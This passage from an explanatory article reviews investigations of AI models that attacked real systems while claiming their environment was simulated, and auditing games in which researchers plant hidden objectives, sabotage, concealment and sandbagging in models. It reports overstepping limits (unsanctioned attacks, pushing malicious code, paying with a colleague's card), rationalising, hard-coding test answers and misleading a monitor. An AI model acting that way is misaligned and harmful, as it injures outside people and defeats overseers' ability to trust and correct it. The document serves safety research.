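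The invented outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each rerun also starts from the earlier transcript, including any harmful steps, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. The results are better evidence of what kept the attack going than of what started it.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results from a separate incident in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code past a software project's maintainer.

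Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the compaction summary from which the model resumed work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that this maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The momentum effect may explain why a single line stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment, since that line was in the latest output, whereas AISI's additions were in a summary of earlier work.

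The AISI team also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one case, a model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the team found favoured a simulation, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes have favoured the maintainer being real. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their diagnoses are not fully independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues reached much the same one from the models' reasoning, answers and reruns, without examining any activations.

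### Looking for unspoken doubt

None of these methods can show whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down. To look for such doubts, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text but can invent details, and a simpler tool called the template lens.

Researchers apply the template lens to a word such as "perhaps" by averaging the model's activations just before that word across a large body of text. They measure how closely a new activation resembles this average. A strong resemblance suggests that the model is in a state that often comes before "perhaps", even if it goes on to write something else. The tool gives only a score for each word, so it can't show what the model might be uncertain about.

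Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal representations in sentences where the model stated without hedging that its environment was simulated. Representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of the token positions in these sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference might reflect doubt about the simulation, or it might reflect the subject, since people usually hedge when they write about whether something is a simulation.

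The NLA evidence was more specific. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted a case only if the surrounding text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned the simulation, so the NLA was not just repeating nearby text. In one case the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the explanation described a real page from the payment company Stripe.

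But the page was real, and as in the browser-game session, the verbalizer may have inferred this from details in the activations, whatever the original model had concluded. Shown these outputs on their own, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of them to be real. Anthropic could check this by running the NLA on simulated exercises that looked equally realistic, but it reports no such baseline. If "real" readings were just as common there, they would not reveal a hidden belief.

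The investigators also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They generated five sets of explanations for each answer and looked for descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". They called the signal stable if at least three of the five sets contained such descriptions at ten or more tokens, which was true of 103 answers (4%).

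Anthropic gives a benign reading of this result. In these answers the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. "Building a justification for continuing" may therefore describe the text rather than reveal a motive behind it.

As a control, Anthropic asked the research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 (about 5%) had a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but it does not say how many of these it checked. If there were only 15, the remainder of the 225, the same rate would produce no signals about half the time. The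 control also can't rule out the benign reading, because when the model stops, its answer contains no argument for continuing that an NLA could describe.

Anthropic says the internal results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It says internal analysis and resampling depend more on how researchers set them up and leave more room for interpretation.

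This ranking is a little awkward because the two most trusted methods rely on the model's own account, which is in doubt. Anthropic also says it has most confidence in results that compare conditions, such as the reruns, because errors by the AI models that graded the outputs matter less there. The reruns are probably the best evidence on whether belief in a simulation caused the attack. The activations support the same conclusion, but the revised diagnosis doesn't depend on them.

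### What Anthropic concluded

The revised diagnosis is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing with a task even when it could lead to harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from 31 August, had already named both, but the company did not yet know whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. The September investigation only partly settled this. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but some reason to question whether its reading of the evidence was entirely genuine. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

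The diagnosis also differs between models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When rerun from one point in its transcript, it accessed the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old barely changed this rate (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Training models to recognise real systems would therefore have done little for Opus 4.7, which needed to check whether it had permission.

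Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. So although the tests can show that newer models behave better under the same conditions, they are a poor guide to how a model would treat real targets it had wrongly decided were fake.

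### The incident that the first search missed

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to find transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed about 141,000 and reported three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, staff found that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Analysing transcripts or activations could not have revealed the fourth incident while its transcript was missing from the collection.

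The simulation explanation also doesn't fit the fourth incident. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times. Its reasoning never described the environment as simulated, though 87% of its reasoning passages treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others.

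Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This makes another large gap in coverage much less likely. Finding the four known incidents again is weaker evidence of how many the search would miss. A search that caught only two thirds of such incidents would still catch all four about 20% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The search also relied on Claude as the reviewer, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one Claude monitor.

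### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic could also search its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning, which AISI could not do. If training had directly rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common over time. But a classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. In the most common form, the model argued that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check.

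Behaviour that more closely matched the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some of which were faulty and could not be solved. The model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulated tasks may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. However, this behaviour also became less common during training, though it remained more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

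Anthropic probably made matters worse by leaving some tasks out of the released model's training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few early "alignment environments", tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without them because employees found that version more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra tasks and about 2.8 afterward. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

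The experiment provides stronger evidence for a remedy than for a cause. The midway copy already reasoned in a biased way, so the problem began before the two versions diverged. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on this scale, yet Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the simulated exercises, and no other model did so in more than 39%. Something besides biased reasoning must have set Mythos 5 apart. The released version had also been penalized for asking unnecessary questions, which could have made it less inclined to stop and check.

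Anthropic suspects that cheating during training is another factor. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. No ordinary Claude model did, including Mythos 5. Such training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the result doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. Comparing the internals of the midway copy with those of its two successors, a method called model diffing, might reveal what the extra tasks changed. Anthropic reports no such comparison, and it found no single root cause.

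### The independent investigation

Anthropic has released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning, but they can't check the activations or the training records. For that, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In July, METR had outlined which questions an outside investigation of such incidents should answer. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing the AISI transcripts with METR.

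As of 5 December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents. It has published two other reports on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is short and based solely on the company's internal risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

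Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Until METR reports on the incidents, the account of what happened inside Mythos 5 depends on Anthropic's own analysis.

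## How often investigators find a planted problem

Anthropic's second search of its transcripts couldn't show how many serious incidents it had missed. A miss rate is the number of problems missed divided by the number present, and nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Overlap between independent investigators' findings can give a rough estimate, but counting misses directly requires a case where somebody already knows what the problems are.

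In a planted-problem test, or auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately trains a flaw into a model. Another group, who don't know what the flaw is, investigates the model, and the first group checks their answer.

### A model with a hidden motive

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues describe an influential game of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly aimed to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training.

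As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, the researchers planted the motive in two stages. They first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Chocolate in every recipe was only a symptom, and to win, an investigator had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited reward models.

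*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the planted flaw. But all four teams were looking for the same flaw, so the result shows little about how often such teams would miss others. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise, because they now knew the answer.

AI agents can start each investigation afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data solved the same game in 13% of runs. The agent often fixated on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance of at least one success. The agents therefore probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step missed some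 correct answers. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

### Winning without the training data

The earlier successes depended heavily on the training data. The 2025 agent could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, including the documents about the Oxford paper. It failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

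Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE only on generic text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. Anthropic reports that the investigator identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the NLA but not the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

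In a typical successful investigation, the investigator asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

So an investigator can sometimes infer the motive from the activations without seeing the documents used to plant it. However, the team trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motive, and someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was probably fair, since the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes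 comparisons with the 2025 scores unreliable.

Searching the training data worked better when the right documents were easy to find. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model", found the invented paper almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there. Training records therefore give a developer a large advantage over outsiders, provided its investigators search the right part. A flaw that nobody planted, however, may have no document that describes it explicitly.

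### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench, a broader test by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

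Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to admit the behaviour. The milder method taught them to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised admissions. Before this training, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

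An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows the results for some of the sets.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
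| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with openings from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best methods uses activations. Without the helper model, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have had the target continue raw text, it never did.

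Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their planted problem from documents and had milder training against admitting it. On these targets, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On targets with stronger training against admitting the problem, the internal tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat.

These averages cover cases with very different success rates. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For one model that opposed AI regulation, an SAE raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, raised it to 14, and openings from the helper model raised it to 15.

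An investigator can also fail to use the right clue when a tool provides it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

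Every model in AuditBench has a planted problem, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has stricter rules. A team wins only if it identifies every model that is hiding its abilities and flags none of the others.

### How the training changes the result

Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The models in the hardest group had learned the behaviours from conversations and had stronger training not to admit to them. A company could therefore double its apparent success rate by changing how it plants the flaws.

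Some apparent misses may be flaws that training never properly planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. The success rates above come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of these showed their planted behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, though not always strongly.

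Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to have one of three medical biases. The biases were favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When it could only chat with the models, it did best on those that openly used the bias in their written reasoning.

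Among the models with the racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, both in their reasoning and in their activations. Among the models with the gender bias, those that were better at chat revealed less in their activations. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage from training can make a test harder or easier than the real task.

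### A rehearsal of a release audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent put the models through simulated scenarios. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then read the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly within two hours.

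The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage, but these were hard to spot among thousands of other notes because the harmless versions also misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy test.

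### How to read a perfect score

Finding three saboteurs out of three proves less than it seems to. Suppose an audit misses each flaw with probability m, independently of the others. It then finds all of n planted flaws with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on m at 95% confidence, find the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

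For three flaws, the upper limit on the miss rate is 63%. For 20 flaws it is about 14%, so an audit that misses one flaw in seven would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. To bring the limit below 5%, a company would have to find 59 planted flaws without a miss, and to bring it below 1%, 299.

Any misses raise the limit. Another agent that Anthropic tested in 2025 found seven of ten planted behaviours. The best estimate of its miss rate is 30%, but by the same standard the true rate could be as high as 61%.

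The formula also assumes that each flaw is a separate test. The 56 AuditBench models share only 14 behaviours, and an investigator who can find a behaviour in one model may well find it in the other three that have it. If an investigator found the behaviour in all 56 models, the limit would be about 19% counting 14 tests, compared with about 5% counting 56. Repeating each investigation 16 times makes the averages more precise but doesn't add new kinds of flaw.

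The planted flaws may be unlike the ones a company wants to find. None of these limits accounts for that possibility, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Training a narrow flaw into a model often leaves signs of it in the activations, even when the conversation is about something else. A tool that reads activations can then detect a concept unrelated to the conversation. A natural error may leave no such anomaly, because its cause can be an ordinary part of the prompt.

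In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on natural behaviours. They built an automated system that looked for odd replies by ordinary models, mostly to real users' prompts, and searched for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused it.

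The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. On Gemma, across all the settings the team tried, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA explanations in only 0.6% of cases.

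All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles or NLAs, and they also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result. The test left out steering and other interventions because these could have revealed the answer. It also covered only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and a developer could investigate those by trying the change. Internal tools might be more useful where no such change exists, such as for finding out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what it did. But the successes on planted flaws are weak evidence that the tools would be more useful in those cases.

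In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models had learned not to admit their behaviour, whereas Gemma made its mistake about the function openly. But investigators in a game usually know there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking, while a developer studying a real model has to decide when to stop.

Finding a flaw also doesn't explain it. An AuditBench investigator only has to name the behaviour, not find its cause. The hidden-motive game requires more, but an investigator can win by showing that the model knows about the reward-model biases, without suppressing that knowledge to check whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.

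Karvonen and colleagues also asked how much the NLAs had contributed to four published explanations, including the one for Claude's replies in the wrong language. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models trained before the NLA paper came out. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 guessed the mismatched training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 in three of ten. An engineer could therefore have got the right theory by asking a chatbot, but would also have had to rule out several wrong ones.

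## Judging whether a developer missed a mechanism

Someone who plants a flaw in a model knows what investigators should find. When outsiders report something new about a real model, as the Tsinghua team did with H-Neurons, no one knew in advance what there was to find, so the developer has to work out whether its own staff should have found it first.

"They missed it" can describe several different failures, and sometimes there was nothing to miss. The table lists five possible outcomes of a review.

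| Outcome | Evidence for it | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | No experiment on the question in the records | Perhaps its list of routine checks |
| Looked with tools that could not show it | A recorded search, which fails again when repeated with the same tools | The tools |
| Saw it and dismissed it | A dated result, with a reason for dropping it | How it judges results, if the reason was bad |
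| Knew and did not publish | A dated record specific enough to predict the outside result | Perhaps its disclosure policy |
| Nothing real to find | The claim fails when others repeat it or add controls | Nothing |

To tell these apart, a reviewer can ask whether the finding replicates, whether it holds in the company's own models, whether dated internal records describe it under another name, whether the existing procedure would have found it, and whether knowing it would have changed a decision. This order makes sense because it avoids searching old records for something that was never there.

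### Checking the claim itself

Some of a paper's claims may hold up better than others, so a company should review each one separately. For example, other groups have confirmed that the neurons Gao and colleagues found can predict false answers to short factual questions, but the later studies didn't repeat the compliance tests.

The next step is to run the published method on the company's own models. Google, Meta and Mistral have a head start because the Tsinghua team used two open models from each, but results for Gemma don't automatically apply to Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to start from scratch, though the method needs little more than public trivia questions and a simple classifier. Cavus and colleagues say their five checks also need little computation.

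The company should compare what the neurons predict and what happens when somebody changes them, rather than look for the same neurons. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of Gemma has no counterpart in Claude, and lists of neurons are a poor guide even within one model. In Gemma, the lists that Cavus and colleagues obtained from biomedical questions and from search-engine questions had no neuron in common. Yet a classifier trained on the search-engine questions had an AUROC of 81% on the biomedical ones, so different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was only 54% because its cut-off was in the wrong place.

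### Hindsight bias

The remaining questions are about the past, and by the time a company asks them, everyone involved knows what the outsiders found. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments.

Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. For others, Fischhoff added a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and in most cases this sentence was false. In one group, students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this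 kind, students who were told an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who read only the account, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference. When students tried to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap was still 9.2 points, and when they guessed how students who hadn't been told had answered, it was 8.7. The outcome also changed which details seemed important. Students who read that the British won gave more weight to British officers having learned caution from early defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, someone who knows about H-Neurons may see an obvious clue in an old chart that shows a few neurons active on wrong answers.

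Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* also found the effect, with average estimates of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But when participants who had answered in hindsight were then given foresight instructions, their estimates fell to 49%, so people may be better at disregarding an outcome than Fischhoff thought. The bias is probably real, but its size varies. An error of about ten points could change a close verdict to one against a company, but it wouldn't make a nearly impossible discovery look easy.

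Hindsight can also lead a company to take credit it hasn't earned. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference that was only borderline significant.

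An engineer who once remarked that some neurons probably had something to do with hallucination could sincerely remember having predicted the H-Neurons result. Developers can therefore easily respond to any outside discovery with "we already knew that." If a company accepts that answer from memory alone, it will never record a miss and will have no reason to improve its methods.

### Searching the records

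The relevant records are experiment logs, memos and results dated before the outside report. Searching them for "hallucination neurons" won't be enough, since the company's researchers would have used their own names for what they found. Gao and colleagues cite two earlier case studies, Lindsey's work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Ferrando's on names in Gemma 2. Two of Ferrando's three co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, are researchers at Google DeepMind. So Google staff had helped publish a possible mechanism for hallucination in a Gemma model before anyone reported H-Neurons.

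The two teams may or may not have found the same mechanism. Ferrando's team measured its features at the end of a name in Gemma 2, while the Tsinghua team measured H-Neurons at the words of the answer in Gemma 3. To compare them, a researcher could find known-name features in Gemma 3, remove them while the model answers trivia questions, and check whether the H-Neurons still predict which answers are false. If the predictions became no better than guessing, and removing random features didn't have the same effect, the two teams had probably found the same signal. If the predictions hardly changed, the H-Neurons carry information that the known-name features don't.

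An old record should count as knowledge of an effect only if a reader could have predicted the effect from it. Suppose a company noted in early 2025 that certain features respond to familiar names and suppress refusals. Someone reading that could have predicted that a few neurons would help to identify false answers to trivia questions, but not that tripling the activity of those neurons makes a model comply with jailbreaks. The company could fairly say that it knew about the first effect but not the second.

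Outsiders can't check a claim that rests on private notes. A company that wants credit for unpublished findings could give dated summaries to an outside evaluator, who would later confirm what they contained without releasing them.

### Repeating the search without the answer

If the records contain nothing relevant, the company can test whether its usual procedure would have found the mechanism. Doctors have a similar problem when breast cancer appears between two screenings and they check whether someone missed it on the earlier mammogram. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew that the images came from these patients classed some of the images as positive more often than reviewers who came across them in their routine work.

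One remedy is to mix in cases with nothing to find. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* added 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not assume there was always something to detect.

A blind rerun of H-Neurons would give new investigators the same model, tools and working time that the company's investigators had in November 2025. Their task would be general, such as finding out why the model gives false answers to factual questions. The organisers would secretly shuffle the labels that mark answers as true or false in some of the data, leaving no mechanism to find there. Cavus and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes scored well even on random control tasks, so an investigator might well report "hallucination neurons" in the shuffled data too. Someone outside the team would then compare the reports with the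 published claim.

By now it may be hard to find interpretability researchers who haven't heard of H-Neurons. An AI investigator trained before December 2025 would avoid this problem, and the company could run it many times. It would be less capable than a current model, which suits a test of what the company could have found at the time.

If the mechanism turns up in three of ten reruns, a single search would have missed it about 70% of the time, so the original miss is weak evidence about the people involved. Three independent searches would have had about a 66% chance of finding it, which is a reason to run more than one search. These figures are rough because, with only ten reruns, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

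When a rerun fails, the investigators' notes may show why. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, in which the radiologist doesn't see the lesion, from misinterpretation, in which the radiologist sees it but doesn't consider it suspicious enough to act on. Investigators can make either mistake. If the relevant neurons never appeared in their results, the company needs better tools or a wider search. If the neurons appeared but the investigators moved on, the company should look at how investigators decide what to pursue.

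A visible clue is not always one that somebody should have acted on. In some studies, up to half of the cancers had left visible findings on earlier mammograms, but these ranged from minor, harmless-looking signs to obvious tumours. A large model likewise contains thousands of neurons whose activity correlates with some kind of error, and investigating most of them would not help explain the error.

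### Whether the discovery would have changed a decision

If Google had known about H-Neurons in the middle of 2025, it could have built a detector for false answers that needed little compute. According to Vaddi and Vaddi, developers would have to calibrate such a detector separately for each subject area, which makes it less useful in a general chatbot. The neurons probably wouldn't have provided a fix, and developers can already measure hallucination with tests that don't use the model's internals and train against it. Knowing about the neurons therefore probably wouldn't have changed any release.

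The over-compliance claim could matter more. If the same neurons cause invented facts, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, a company that trained its model to be more agreeable would have a reason to test for all three. Little evidence supports the claim, so a company would learn more by repeating the four compliance tests with random neurons as a control than by debating who should have found the neurons first.

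There are reasons to treat every outside discovery as a gap in the company's process. The company has at least as much access to its model as anyone who downloads it, and usually far more. It may also be impossible to tell at the time which discoveries will prove important. And if a miss counts only when it affects a decision, the company can excuse itself, because its own managers are the ones who say whether they would have decided differently.

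The case against counting every fact a developer missed is that a model with billions of weights has endless facts to find. Thousands of outside researchers will always find some that the company's staff did not, and most will have no practical use. Counting them all would also penalise developers who release their weights. Outsiders could look for H-Neurons in Gemma, Llama and Mistral because those models are free to download. They couldn't look in Claude, so the lack of a similar report about Claude doesn't show that Anthropic searches better.

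Fischhoff's paper supports a position between these two. It argues that surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair to blame people for them without also admitting that the system is fallible and improving it. A commentary printed with the paper describes a similar dispute in medicine, between people who want to trace each past error to its cause and people who would rather anticipate future risks. The commentator prefers anticipating risks but warns that hindsight can distort both approaches.

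On balance, a company should log every outside finding that replicates, so it can see what kinds of things its methods tend to miss. It should call a miss a failure only if a reasonable search would have found the mechanism and knowing about it would have changed something important. To apply the second condition honestly, the company could write down before each release which discoveries would delay that release.

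### Which outcome fits H-Neurons

The best verdict so far on the idea that hallucination depends on a few special neurons is that there was nothing real to find, though nobody has tested the idea directly. There is a real signal that predicts hallucination, so the other four outcomes remain possible for that claim.

Google is the easiest case because the work on Gemma 2 shows that its researchers looked for internal causes of hallucination. They may have used a sparse autoencoder, which picks out features rather than single neurons. It couldn't have shown H-Neurons as such, but it could have revealed the same signal in another form. The published work doesn't show whether Google also ran a sparse classifier on Gemma's neurons.

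Much less is known about Meta and Mistral. The Tsinghua team and Cheang's group both studied the internals of the two companies' models, but as outsiders. The public record doesn't show whether either company never looked for the signal, saw it and dismissed it, or used it privately. Dismissing it might have been reasonable, since researchers already knew that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is right. Judging by the later studies, a team that found a few predictive neurons and moved on would have lost little.

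Outsiders can't run the method on Claude or on the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic had published its own account of hallucination in Haiku before the H-Neurons paper appeared. Only Anthropic, or an evaluator with access to the activations, could find out whether Claude has neurons like those in Gemma and whether they are related to the can't-answer features.

### Estimating what nobody has found

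Outside findings can also help a company estimate how much both sides have missed. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included a large part of the population.

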